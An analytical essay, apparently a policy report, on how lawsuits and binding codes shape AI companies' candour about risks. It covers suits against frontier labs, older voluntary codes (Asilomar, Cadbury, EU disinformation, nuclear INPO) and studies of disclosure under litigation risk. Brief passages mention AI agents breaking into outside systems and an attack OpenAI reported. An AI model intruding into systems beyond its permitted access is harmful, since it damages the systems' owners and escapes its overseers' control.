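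The securities filing is harder to dismiss because Anthropic made the statement itself. In November, just before selling shares to the public, the company wrote that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". Federal law required Anthropic to tell investors about its major risks, so if it had left the statement out to keep the nonprofits from quoting it, it would have risked a securities suit.

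A lead paint case shows how knowledge of a danger can support a nuisance claim. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. The cities and counties had to prove the companies' knowledge from historical records, whereas the nonprofits can quote executives who are still in charge. But the paint was already on walls where children lived, and the court could order the companies to pay for its removal, while much of the harm the nonprofits fear has not happened.

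The first obstacle is standing, which the nonprofits, like LASST, try to establish by saying they had to divert resources from other work. A private party suing over a public nuisance must ordinarily also have suffered a special injury, different from the public's. The nonprofits may try to avoid this requirement by suing under the UCL, but a judge could apply it anyway.

Causation is easier to show for some of the five practices than for others. The nonprofits can point to incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, and an order against hacking would directly address such incidents. Their claims about superintelligence rest mainly on predictions. The companies could answer that a California order would not stop developers elsewhere, so the danger might remain even if all five companies obeyed.

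The companies can also argue that the legislature should decide whether to impose a freeze. California courts may decline a UCL claim if deciding it would mean making complex economic policy or taking over a regulator's work. To enforce a freeze, a judge would have to define what counts as a new frontier model, distinguish research from development, and decide when the freeze should end. They could add that SB 53 regulates frontier AI without banning it. The UCL does not apply to conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted, but a law that requires safety documents does not clearly permit every model those documents describe.

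The climate litigation shows that a company can acknowledge a danger and still win. In 2018, a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed nuisance claims by San Francisco and Oakland against five oil companies, although both sides accepted that fossil fuels cause global warming. He thought the other branches of government needed to solve the problem. An appeals court later set aside his decision because it found no proper basis for federal jurisdiction, so the dismissal is not a precedent.

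Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). No defendant had filed an answer by the day after the suit began.

### The suit against slowing down

While the nonprofits want a court to stop the companies, some customers are suing them for allegedly agreeing to slow down. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slower development. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported the idea the same day. Six days later, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in federal court, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the exchange was an illegal agreement that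 would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition unreasonably, but a company may independently make the same decision as its rivals. In 2007, the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement, not merely similar behaviour. The subscribers have unusually direct evidence, because rivals publicly answered a proposal within hours. Yet the executives could have meant only that they liked the idea or wanted the government to act. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that the subscribers also allege the coordination began months earlier. Private discussions about specific limits would be much stronger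 evidence than the public replies.

Amodei and Altman both mentioned the legal problem. Amodei suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The subscribers could cite this as proof that he knew an agreement might be illegal, while Anthropic could cite it as proof that he wanted permission first. Altman wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to begin work on public confidence in safety. His statement is more useful to the subscribers, although a company can also begin such work alone, without an agreement.

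The companies' good intentions may not be a sufficient defense. In 1978, an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that competitors could not justify a ban on price competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Courts are more tolerant of shared technical standards, so an agreement on how to test models would be legally safer than an agreement to delay them. The subscribers must also show that they lost something, which will be difficult if the companies kept releasing better models.

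The subscribers accept that the companies can lawfully ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Antitrust law protects joint lobbying, even for rules that would reduce competition. An AI company therefore takes less legal risk by urging the government to slow the whole industry than by urging its rivals to slow down with it.

In June, before the suit, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause Anthropic had raised as a possibility. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* quotes Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, saying that his staff talk "every single day" about information-sharing and collaboration among companies.

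### What each plaintiff needs from the companies' words

| Plaintiffs | Statements they use | What the statements could help prove | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits | Executives' warnings and Anthropic's securities filing | The companies knew of catastrophic risks | An unlawful practice, a loss, and a remedy a court can manage |
| LASST | OpenAI's account of the attack | What the agents did and what OpenAI knew beforehand | That OpenAI acted "knowingly", and a loss |
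| AI subscribers | Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies | The companies agreed to slow development | An actual agreement, harm to competition, and a loss |

The nonprofits' case is stronger if the warnings are accurate. The subscribers' case hardly depends on whether AI is dangerous, because they object to what the companies allegedly agreed to do about the danger. LASST needs details of a single event, so its suit threatens candour the most of the three. A company will probably keep discussing AI's general risks because investors, customers and governments expect it to, but it can more easily leave out the dates and failures that make an incident report useful to other developers.

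But OpenAI could not have prevented a suit by publishing nothing, because Hugging Face had discovered the attack on its own and the state could demand records. Silence would have made LASST's complaint less detailed and given other companies less to learn from.

A pause could also help a company in one of these suits and hurt it in another. In September, Florida asked the judge in its consumer protection case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It could cite that pause in the nonprofits' suit to argue that a court-ordered freeze is unnecessary. The subscribers could cite the same pause as the slowdown that they allege the companies agreed on. OpenAI's best answer to them would be evidence that it stopped because of its own test results or Florida's demand, and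 had no understanding with its rivals that they would stop too.

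## Voluntary codes that became binding in other industries

The lawsuits against AI companies are too recent to show whether legal pressure makes those companies less candid, but some other voluntary codes have a longer record. Biologists wrote one for genetic engineering, a British committee wrote one for company boards, and online platforms wrote one on disinformation. A research funder, a stock exchange and the European Union later gave these codes force. American nuclear operators have also set their own standards since 1979, but those have remained voluntary.

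| | Genetic engineering | UK company boards | EU disinformation | US nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the code | Scientists | A committee that the stock exchange helped set up | Online platforms and advertisers | Plant operators |
| What gave it force | Conditions on research grants | A stock exchange rule | An EU law with audits and fines | Peer pressure and insurance |
| How long that took | 16 months | About 7 months | Almost 7 years | It never became binding |
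| Participation | Almost complete among academic scientists | All listed companies | Twitter left and others narrowed their promises | Every operator, but few start-ups |
| Candour | Open about hazards, less so about money | Many empty explanations | Regular reports on fewer promises | Frank by its own account, but secret |

### Biologists who asked for official rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In one early experiment, John Morrow at Stanford University put animal genes into bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) explains that the experiment increased fears of dangerous genes escaping from laboratories, but also encouraged people who hoped to build businesses on the technique.

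In July 1974, a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in the journal *Science* asking colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee and consider guidelines. Like Karnofsky and Amodei, they wanted their own restraint to lead to official rules. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

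About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and most of them agreed to resume recombinant DNA research under strict guidelines. Experiments judged more dangerous would need a more secure laboratory or bacteria too weak to survive outside one. An NIH committee recommended using the Asilomar rules as a stopgap, and the NIH issued its own guidelines in June 1976.

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research had force because the agency could withdraw its funding. In 1981, it took grants away from Martin Cline, a California doctor who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval. Most academic biologists could not afford to lose NIH funding, but companies that took none could legally ignore the rules. Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy had urged President Gerald Ford to find ways to apply the guidelines to everyone, and Congress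 had considered several bills, but none passed.

The NIH also relaxed the rules as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). This is the reverse of the ratchet in Laffont and Tirole's model. Scientists who reported that their experiments were safe could expect looser rules, so they had less reason to hide what they learned.

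The scientists could not choose which officials responded to their warnings. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about a ban that would have stopped the research at Harvard and MIT. The council imposed a moratorium and lifted it early the next year. The warnings had helped make genetic engineering a public issue, although Harvard's plan to build a high-security laboratory in the city also provoked the dispute.

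Scientists at Asilomar openly discussed the hazards, but not the patent that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco were seeking on the basic technique. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) describes how a man who knew about the patent kept quiet because the news would probably have wrecked the meeting. Participants might have suspected the inventors of supporting any rules that would end the moratorium. The patent eventually earned about $255 million.

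Once a laboratory could lose its funding for breaking the rules, researchers also had a reason to hide mistakes. In March 1977, a UCSF team learned that it had accidentally broken the guidelines by copying a rat insulin gene in carrier DNA that the NIH had approved only provisionally. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work, but the public didn't learn of the breach until *Science* reported it that September. Fear of NIH penalties may explain the delay, but the team was also racing rivals to produce insulin in bacteria and wanted to protect its scientific reputation.

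Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) argue in *Self-Regulation of Science* that scientists can regulate themselves effectively, based on the history of the first NIH guidelines. The scientists wrote most of the principles, but a government agency paid for their research and could stop paying, so the case is less encouraging for industries without a dominant funder.

### British boards that must comply or explain

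In 1991, after a series of British corporate scandals, the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury. Its 1992 code made 19 recommendations. For example, a company should not let one person dominate the board as both chairman and chief executive, and it should have an audit committee with at least three outside directors. The committee preferred self-regulation, but warned that legislation would probably follow if companies ignored its advice.

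The Stock Exchange then made reporting on the code a condition of listing. Listed companies did not have to follow the code, but they had to state whether they had complied and give reasons for any departure. *Compliance with the Cadbury Code* explains that the committee wanted companies to begin reporting with financial years ending after 30 June 1993.

If one person serves as both chairman and chief executive, the company can either split the two jobs or explain why it hasn't. It might explain that its chief executive resigned in March and the chairman is filling in until September. But it can also satisfy the rule by writing that the board "considers the arrangement appropriate", without giving investors a reason.

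Among 245 non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004, compliance with the code's successor rose, but companies that departed from it often gave standard, uninformative reasons. Higher compliance is not always a good sign, because a company with a sound reason to depart from the code may follow it anyway to avoid having to defend a departure.

Shareholders were supposed to police companies' explanations, as sceptical buyers keep sellers honest in Grossman's model. But British investors seldom pressed companies. An article in Board Agenda argues that this kept explanations poor, and recommends an oversight body to monitor their quality. On the code's twentieth anniversary, Baroness Hogg, the FRC's chairman, said that "comply or explain" had achieved a lot but was in many ways "still a work in progress".

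Participation did not fall, because a company could escape the duty only by giving up its listing. The duty also exposed departures that companies might otherwise have kept private. But it could not make companies give good explanations, because nobody with power over them judged their reasons. SB 53 has a similar weakness, since it does not require anyone to judge the reasons a developer gives for changing its safety framework.

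### Platforms that narrowed their promises before the audits

In 2018, Facebook, Google, Twitter and several advertising groups, under pressure from the European Commission, agreed on a code of practice against disinformation. Their promises included cutting off advertising revenue to those who spread it and acting against fake accounts. They revised the code in June 2022. The new version had 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, and companies could choose which commitments to accept.

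The signatories expected the 2022 version to gain legal weight under the Digital Services Act. This EU law requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce "systemic risks", including threats to elections, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The signatories themselves asked for the conversion in October 2024 (Hermanns, 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). The Commission approved it in February 2025.

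Since 1 July 2025, independent auditors have checked each year whether the large platforms keep the commitments they accepted. The Commission also uses the code as a benchmark to judge whether a platform has done enough about disinformation. The platforms had a reason to want this, because they must reduce the risk whether or not they sign, and EUbusiness notes that full adherence to the code may count as an appropriate way to do so.

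But before the audits began, the platforms reduced the number of commitments that auditors would check. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* found that Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok had considerably scaled back their promises. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* reports that Microsoft's LinkedIn objected to the fact-checking measures as not "reasonably adapted" to its service. TikTok would accept some of them if similar services did the same, and Meta would "continue to evaluate" whether the fact-checking chapter applied to Facebook and Instagram.

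Annual audits give platforms a reason to drop commitments in this way. Suppose one platform accepts 40 commitments and keeps 36, while another accepts 25 and keeps them all. The first does more against disinformation, but its auditor reports four failures and the second's reports none. The first platform is therefore in a worse legal position, unless the Commission penalises platforms for the commitments they decline.

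Twitter left the code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. The EU commissioner Thierry Breton replied that its legal obligations would remain, and the Digital Services Act began to apply to Twitter that August. The company, now called X, stayed out when the other major platforms accepted the conversion in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act for offences such as misleading verification badges, not for leaving the code.

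It is hard to tell how much the coming audits caused the retreat. Musk had already cut Twitter's moderation staff and objected to much of this work on principle. Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, the same month signatories sent the Commission their documents for the conversion. By then American politics had turned against fact-checking, and the programmes cost money. TikTok's condition suggests it also worried about bearing costs its competitors avoided. But the companies already had some of these motives while the code was purely voluntary, and its legal weight gave them a deadline to act.

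The platforms that stayed in the code still report every six months. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) describes the first full set since the code's conversion, covering July to December 2025. The reports keep the public informed, but they mostly contain the companies' own accounts of what they do, so longer reports on fewer commitments may be no more candid.

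### Nuclear operators who criticise each other in private

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that following the regulations had not been enough, and recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year.

INPO cannot fine a plant or shut it down. Its inspectors visit every plant and compare it with standards stricter than the law's. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an investigation for Congress, found that INPO inspected each plant about once every 17 months. INPO gave its reports to member utilities and to an insurer the utilities had jointly set up. The chief executives also had to attend meetings to discuss the results. The chairman of one utility told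 Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant, but knew less about two of his coal plants.

The government's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had limited access to INPO's reports. Its inspector at each plant had to read them and check that the utility had told the NRC about every significant safety problem, but NRC staff were not to keep the reports, copy them or use them as a basis for regulatory action. The law separately required utilities to report certain events to the NRC, which published those reports. The public could therefore learn the basic facts of such an event, but not INPO's criticism of how the utility ran its plant.

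INPO told GAO that publishing its reports would reduce the "openness and candor" of the people it interviewed. It argued that utilities would become defensive and aim only to meet the legal minimum. This is the clearest argument for confidentiality in any of the four histories, but it is a prediction by an organisation that wanted to keep its reports secret. GAO passed it on without testing it, and nobody outside the industry could compare what plant workers told INPO with what they would have said in public.

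Secrecy also kept some safety information from the public. The NRC was issuing about 90 public safety notices a year. In about 12 cases over two years, it decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about a type of relief valve with badly adjusted parts at three plants. They dropped it when INPO sent operators its own report, so people living near the plants did not learn that the problem might affect other reactors. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

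INPO's private criticism did not always lead to repairs either. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after discovering that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked much better after the state had intervened. INPO pressed the utility's board to act, and the company's top executives left.

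### How a court protected voluntary reports

In 1984, the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a set of reports on significant events at nuclear plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had compiled the reports partly from candid comments by plant employees. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to see federal records, but exempts confidential commercial information that the government obtains from private parties.

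Under a 1974 ruling, such information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get similar information in future, or substantially harm the provider's competitive position. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had to decide whether publication would worsen the reports the NRC received or make the agency less effective, and he ruled for the NRC.

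The group appealed, and in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), seven of eleven D.C. Circuit judges sided with the NRC. The majority kept the 1974 test for information that companies must provide. For information they provide voluntarily, it set an easier test, which lets an agency withhold anything the provider would not normally make public. The judges reasoned that a company can stop volunteering information if the government publishes it, but must keep filing reports that the law requires.

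The court held that the NRC's power to demand INPO's reports did not matter because the NRC had never used it, as the Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) explains. An agency could therefore accept voluntary reports and easily keep them secret, or demand them and have to meet a stricter test to withhold them. Turning a voluntary reporting scheme into a legal duty could leave participants with less confidentiality.

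The US Supreme Court removed much of this difference in 2019, and companies can now protect compulsory reports almost as easily as voluntary ones. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a newspaper had asked for data on how much individual shops received through the food stamp programme. The court abandoned the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

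According to *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (Varadarajan, 2024), two later rulings limit that protection. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York brought back the question of whether disclosure would cause harm. In 2023, in a case about the names of companies that supplied a drug for executions, the appeals court in Washington held that information does not become "commercial" merely because publishing it might bring bad publicity and lose a company business. That ruling makes it harder to withhold a report just because it is embarrassing. INPO's reports would probably still qualify for protection, because the 1992 court had separately agreed that they were commercial. According to a Department of Justice guide, courts in Washington also continued to apply the 1992 test after 2019.

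An AI company that voluntarily gives test results to CAISI, the federal testing centre, could ask for similar protection. But protection under FOIA, like SB 53's confidentiality rules, only limits what the public may see, and officials could still use the report. Nuclear operators were protected by the NRC's instructions to its staff as well as the court's ruling, while the June 2026 order on AI testing gives companies no protection as clear.

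### Voluntary oversight as a reason for less regulation

The standards of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) have never become law. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, although membership is voluntary. Insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The members also believe that one serious accident could ruin all of them. Research at MIT in 1998 linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns, and avoiding these shutdowns saves money as well as reducing risk.

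Newer companies see less reason to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources belongs to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's approach because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Others said they might join, and most have not yet operated a reactor. INPO kept its members for decades without legal compulsion, but they were similar companies that had all been affected by the same accident.

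Officials have treated INPO's success as a reason to do less. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. A former NRC official told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. A voluntary code can therefore lead the state to withdraw as well as to intervene. If the start-ups stay outside INPO, they would have fewer government inspections and no oversight from INPO.

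### Why participants stayed or left

Participants stayed where leaving would have meant losing something they needed, such as research grants, a stock exchange listing or affordable insurance. Twitter lost little by leaving the disinformation code, because it could still operate in Europe and the same law applied to it either way. The other platforms could keep the benefits of membership while dropping the promises they disliked. SB 53 likewise lets AI developers weaken their own frameworks. If these cases are a guide, a requirement that companies keep their promises needs a minimum standard for those promises.

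Candour depended more on who could use the information. INPO's reviewers reported problems to people who could fix them, and the regulator had agreed not to penalise operators on the basis of those criticisms. Confidential reporting of aviation incidents relies on a similar bargain. British boards, by contrast, wrote for the public and had little to gain from a revealing explanation. But INPO's secrecy was tolerable only because the law already required operators to report important events publicly. Without such public reports, a confidential scheme would leave the public dependent on the industry's word.

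AI companies may find INPO's arrangement hard to copy. In 1979, most American utilities served separate regions and did not compete for customers, so a utility that admitted a mistake to another was unlikely to lose business. An AI company that describes a dangerous new ability to its rivals may help them catch up, as Ding's model of safety warnings suggests. INPO's members also agreed on what an accident looked like, while AI developers still disagree about which test results should cause alarm.

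These four cases are well-known examples, not a random sample, so they cannot show how often voluntary codes become binding. People remember Asilomar largely because official guidelines followed it, and codes that faded away left fewer records. The cases also leave out other paths, such as the FTC's enforcement of privacy policies one company at a time. No one measured candour in the same way before and after a code became binding, so the evidence about it consists of individual episodes and participants' own accounts.

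Like INPO, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme stayed voluntary. The American trade association adopted it in 1988, after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had not improved their environmental performance faster than other chemical companies. At the time, the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalty for members that ignored it. INPO, by contrast, had regular inspections, chief executives who had to answer to their peers, and a regulator that could close a plant.

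## Statistical studies of disclosure under legal risk

The histories of older codes provide only scattered examples, but researchers in some fields have counted what companies disclosed before and after their legal risk changed. Most of these studies concern American companies and lawsuits by their shareholders. Others cover companies that reported their own pollution violations, and NASA has collected confidential reports of pilots' mistakes since 1976. None of this research is about AI, and its results conflict. Schantl and Wagenhofer, two accounting scholars, call the effect of litigation risk on disclosure "a contentious issue".

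### Companies that shareholders have sued

American listed companies must publish their earnings every quarter, but they can choose whether to forecast them. Like many statements about AI risk, these forecasts are voluntary and uncertain, and a plaintiff can quote them later. When earnings disappoint and the share price drops, shareholders often bring a class action on behalf of everyone who bought shares while the company was allegedly misleading investors.

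*Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2008) compared companies' disclosures before and after 827 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2005. After a suit, companies were less likely to forecast their earnings or hold a conference call about them. When they did forecast, they looked less far ahead, gave numbers less often and used wider ranges. For example, a company that had once predicted earnings of $1.00 to $1.05 a share might now predict $0.90 to $1.15. The forecasts were about as accurate as before. Companies cut back even though federal law has, since 1995, protected many forecasts that carry meaningful warnings, somewhat as SB 53's good-faith exception protects honest statements about catastrophic risk.

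The main weakness of Rogers and Van Buskirk's study is that shareholders do not sue companies at random. A company that has just lost much of its market value may disclose less for reasons other than the lawsuit. Rogers and Van Buskirk adjusted for changes of chief executive and economy-wide trends, but could not adjust for every effect of a crisis. Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, accepted that disclosure fell but questioned how to interpret this, since managers treat good and bad news differently.

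*Does litigation change managers' beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?* (Billings et al., 2021) examines forecasts of good and bad news separately. It covers 654 suits from 2001 to 2015 and matches each sued company with a similar one that had not been sued. Total forecasting fell relative to the matched companies, as Rogers and Van Buskirk would have expected. But forecasts of bad news rose from 0.50 to 0.64 per quarter (28%), while forecasts of good news fell by about a fifth. Many companies that had never given forecasts began to do so.

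The sued companies may simply have had more bad news to report. In the year after the suits, their shares lost 0.9% on average, while those of the matched companies gained 17.5%. Billings and colleagues adjusted for other influences on disclosure, but it is hard to adjust fully for a gap that large. More warnings also do not necessarily mean more candour. The share of quarters in which sued companies beat analysts' estimates by a wide margin rose from 4.8% to 9.8%, which suggests that some managers were deliberately lowering analysts' expectations. An AI company could similarly protect itself by issuing broad warnings that reveal less than one specific test result.

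### Court rulings and state laws that changed the risk

A change in the law that affects only some companies gives better evidence, because the companies did not cause it. In 1999, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states made class actions harder to bring by requiring shareholders to allege facts strongly suggesting that managers had been "deliberately reckless". In other parts of the country, ordinary recklessness was enough. The number of suits fell by 50% more in the western states than elsewhere.

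Houston, Lin and colleagues, in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that the western companies disclosed less after the ruling, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of lawsuits keeps companies quiet. The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) gives the main figures. Houston and colleagues matched 467 western companies with 467 others and followed them from four years before the ruling to four years after. Before the ruling, the two groups were about equally likely to issue a forecast, but afterwards the western companies were about 6% less likely to. Three years after the ruling, they averaged 2.5 forecasts a year, against 3.5 for the others. The fall was concentrated in forecasts of bad news.

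The timing is a weak point because three years after the ruling was 2002, when the collapse in technology shares had hit California hard, and matching may not fully correct for that. However, the pattern reversed after a 2007 Supreme Court decision made the standard more uniform across the country, and companies in Nevada became less likely to issue forecasts after a 2001 state law reduced their legal risk. Coincidence is unlikely to explain all three results. Naughton and colleagues (2019) similarly found that companies with more of their trading abroad cut back more on forecasts after a 2010 Supreme Court ruling ended American suits over shares bought on foreign exchanges.

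State laws on another kind of lawsuit, the derivative suit, seem to have had the opposite effect. In these suits, shareholders sue a company's managers on its behalf, for instance over illegal acts or self-dealing. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states began requiring shareholders to ask the board to sue before doing so themselves. Boards usually refuse, because most of their members are often defendants, and judges typically accept the refusal.

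*Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) compared companies incorporated in states with and without these laws, using 30,873 company-years from 1998 to 2007. The study estimates that an average company issued about 29% more earnings forecasts, based on a 12% rise on the study's logarithmic scale. Managers' discussions of results in annual reports grew by about 7%, and voluntary reports of company events became about 8% more frequent. Companies forecast both good and bad news more often, and used narrower ranges. The increase was concentrated among companies that had been more likely to face a derivative suit.

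The estimate for forecasts relies on only the last five states to adopt such a law, because reliable data on forecasts begin in 1998. More seriously, the laws may not have reduced lawsuits at all. Bourveau and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that derivative suits fell by a third. But Donelson, Kettell and colleagues, in *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, collected data on derivative suits from 1996 to 2015 and found no meaningful effect. Such suits were rare in these states before and after the change.

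Managers could still have believed that their risk had fallen and disclosed more for that reason. In *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*, a summary of a four-author paper, co-author Toynbee (2021) responds that small changes to the statistical model altered the results for disclosure and other outcomes, and that many of these outcomes had begun to change before the laws took effect. Bourveau and colleagues had checked for such early changes in disclosure and found none. Given this dispute, their study is weak evidence that legal risk discourages companies from disclosing information. The evidence from the western states is stronger because the number of suits clearly fell.

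### Why the results conflict

Shareholders can sue a company over what it said or what it failed to disclose. In 43% of the suits that Billings and colleagues studied, the plaintiffs alleged that managers had given no warning of bad news. In the other 57%, managers had given a warning that the plaintiffs called inadequate. An optimistic forecast that turns out wrong creates legal risk, whereas an early warning reduces it. A greater threat of lawsuits can therefore lead the same company to publish fewer optimistic forecasts and more warnings. A study that counts all forecasts together may find that the total rises or falls, depending on which change is larger.

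This does not explain everything, since Bourveau and colleagues found that good and bad news both increased. Boone, Fich and Griffin (2023), in *Shareholder litigation risk and the information environment*, note that class actions concern disclosure itself, while derivative suits can concern almost any misconduct, so weakening derivative suits may change how managers run the company as well as what they disclose. After the state laws, companies published more, but the information gap between investors widened. After the 1999 ruling, companies published less, and the gap did not change significantly. The number of forecasts is therefore a poor measure of how much the public learns.

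Legal risk also affects wording. Nelson and Pritchard (2007), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure: The Use of Meaningful Cautionary Language*, found that companies at greater risk of suits used more cautionary language, updated it more, and made it easier to read. Companies added warnings when their risk rose but did not remove them when it fell. Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures*, found instead that litigation risk made financial disclosures harder to read. Both findings can be true, because the 1995 law rewards meaningful warnings but does not similarly reward clarity in the rest of a disclosure. If AI companies behave in the same way, their safety reports will accumulate caveats that remain after the legal reason for them has gone.

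A forecast is different from an admission of wrongdoing. Pfarrer and colleagues followed more than 2,500 listed companies for eight years, during which 170 voluntarily corrected their past earnings. Companies were more likely to do so under informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely under formal sanctions by regulators. This fits INPO's reliance on peer pressure among nuclear operators. But regulators do not choose their targets at random, and a company under investigation may have more to hide.

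### What companies confessed to the EPA

In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to offer lower fines to companies that reported their own violations. An EPA fine has two parts. One takes back what the company gained by breaking the rule, for example by not buying a filter, and the other, the "gravity" part, punishes it. Under the Audit Policy, as revised in 2000, the agency waives the whole gravity part if a company:

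- finds the violation through a systematic programme of self-inspection;
- reports it within 21 days, before the government or a plaintiff prompts it to;
- corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent another;
- cooperates with the agency throughout.

A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation by chance gets a 75% reduction. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused or might cause serious harm.

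The EPA cited the number of disclosures as proof of success. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared about 3,400 violations from 137 Audit Policy cases with roughly 20,000 that the EPA had pursued through ordinary enforcement between 1994 and 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but 17% of the others. In one much-publicised case, the telephone company GTE disclosed 511 failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The average fine per violation, before any discount, was $5,674 for self-reported violations and $17,800 for those in the agency's ordinary administrative cases.

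The structure of the discount may explain this. Suppose that the gravity part is a fraction *x* of the total fine and that the EPA has a probability *p* of finding the violation by itself. A company that confesses pays 1 − *x* of the fine, and one that stays silent expects to pay *p* of it. Confessing is cheaper if

*x* > 1 − *p*.

If the chance of detection is 20%, a company gains by confessing only when the gravity part exceeds 80% of the fine, whatever the fine's total size. In GTE's case it was 98%, because leaving out some paperwork had saved the company very little. For a factory that saved a lot of money by not treating its waste, the gravity part might be only 40%. The factory would pay the other 60% of the fine if it confessed, but only 20% on average if it did not.

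Private lawsuits may have the same effect. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that citizens could seldom sue over a corrected paperwork failure but could more easily sue over illegal emissions, and the EPA could waive its own penalty but not a plaintiff's claim. They also suggest that paperwork failures may be cheaper to find, and that some companies may have reported small violations to distract inspectors from large ones. They could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

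The comparison has limits. The policy excludes serious harm, which alone would make the confessions look minor, and the ordinary cases include only violations the EPA chose to pursue. Three large cases also supplied over 40% of the self-reported violations, but when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only one violation per case, reporting failures still made up more than 70%. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, use of the policy peaked in 2005 and then dropped, and in August 2008 the EPA announced two initiatives to encourage reports of more serious violations, those causing real health and environmental problems.

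A safe harbour that waived only one agency's fine could lead AI companies to report late paperwork and harmless test failures but not serious incidents.

### Whether inspections and immunity lead to more confessions

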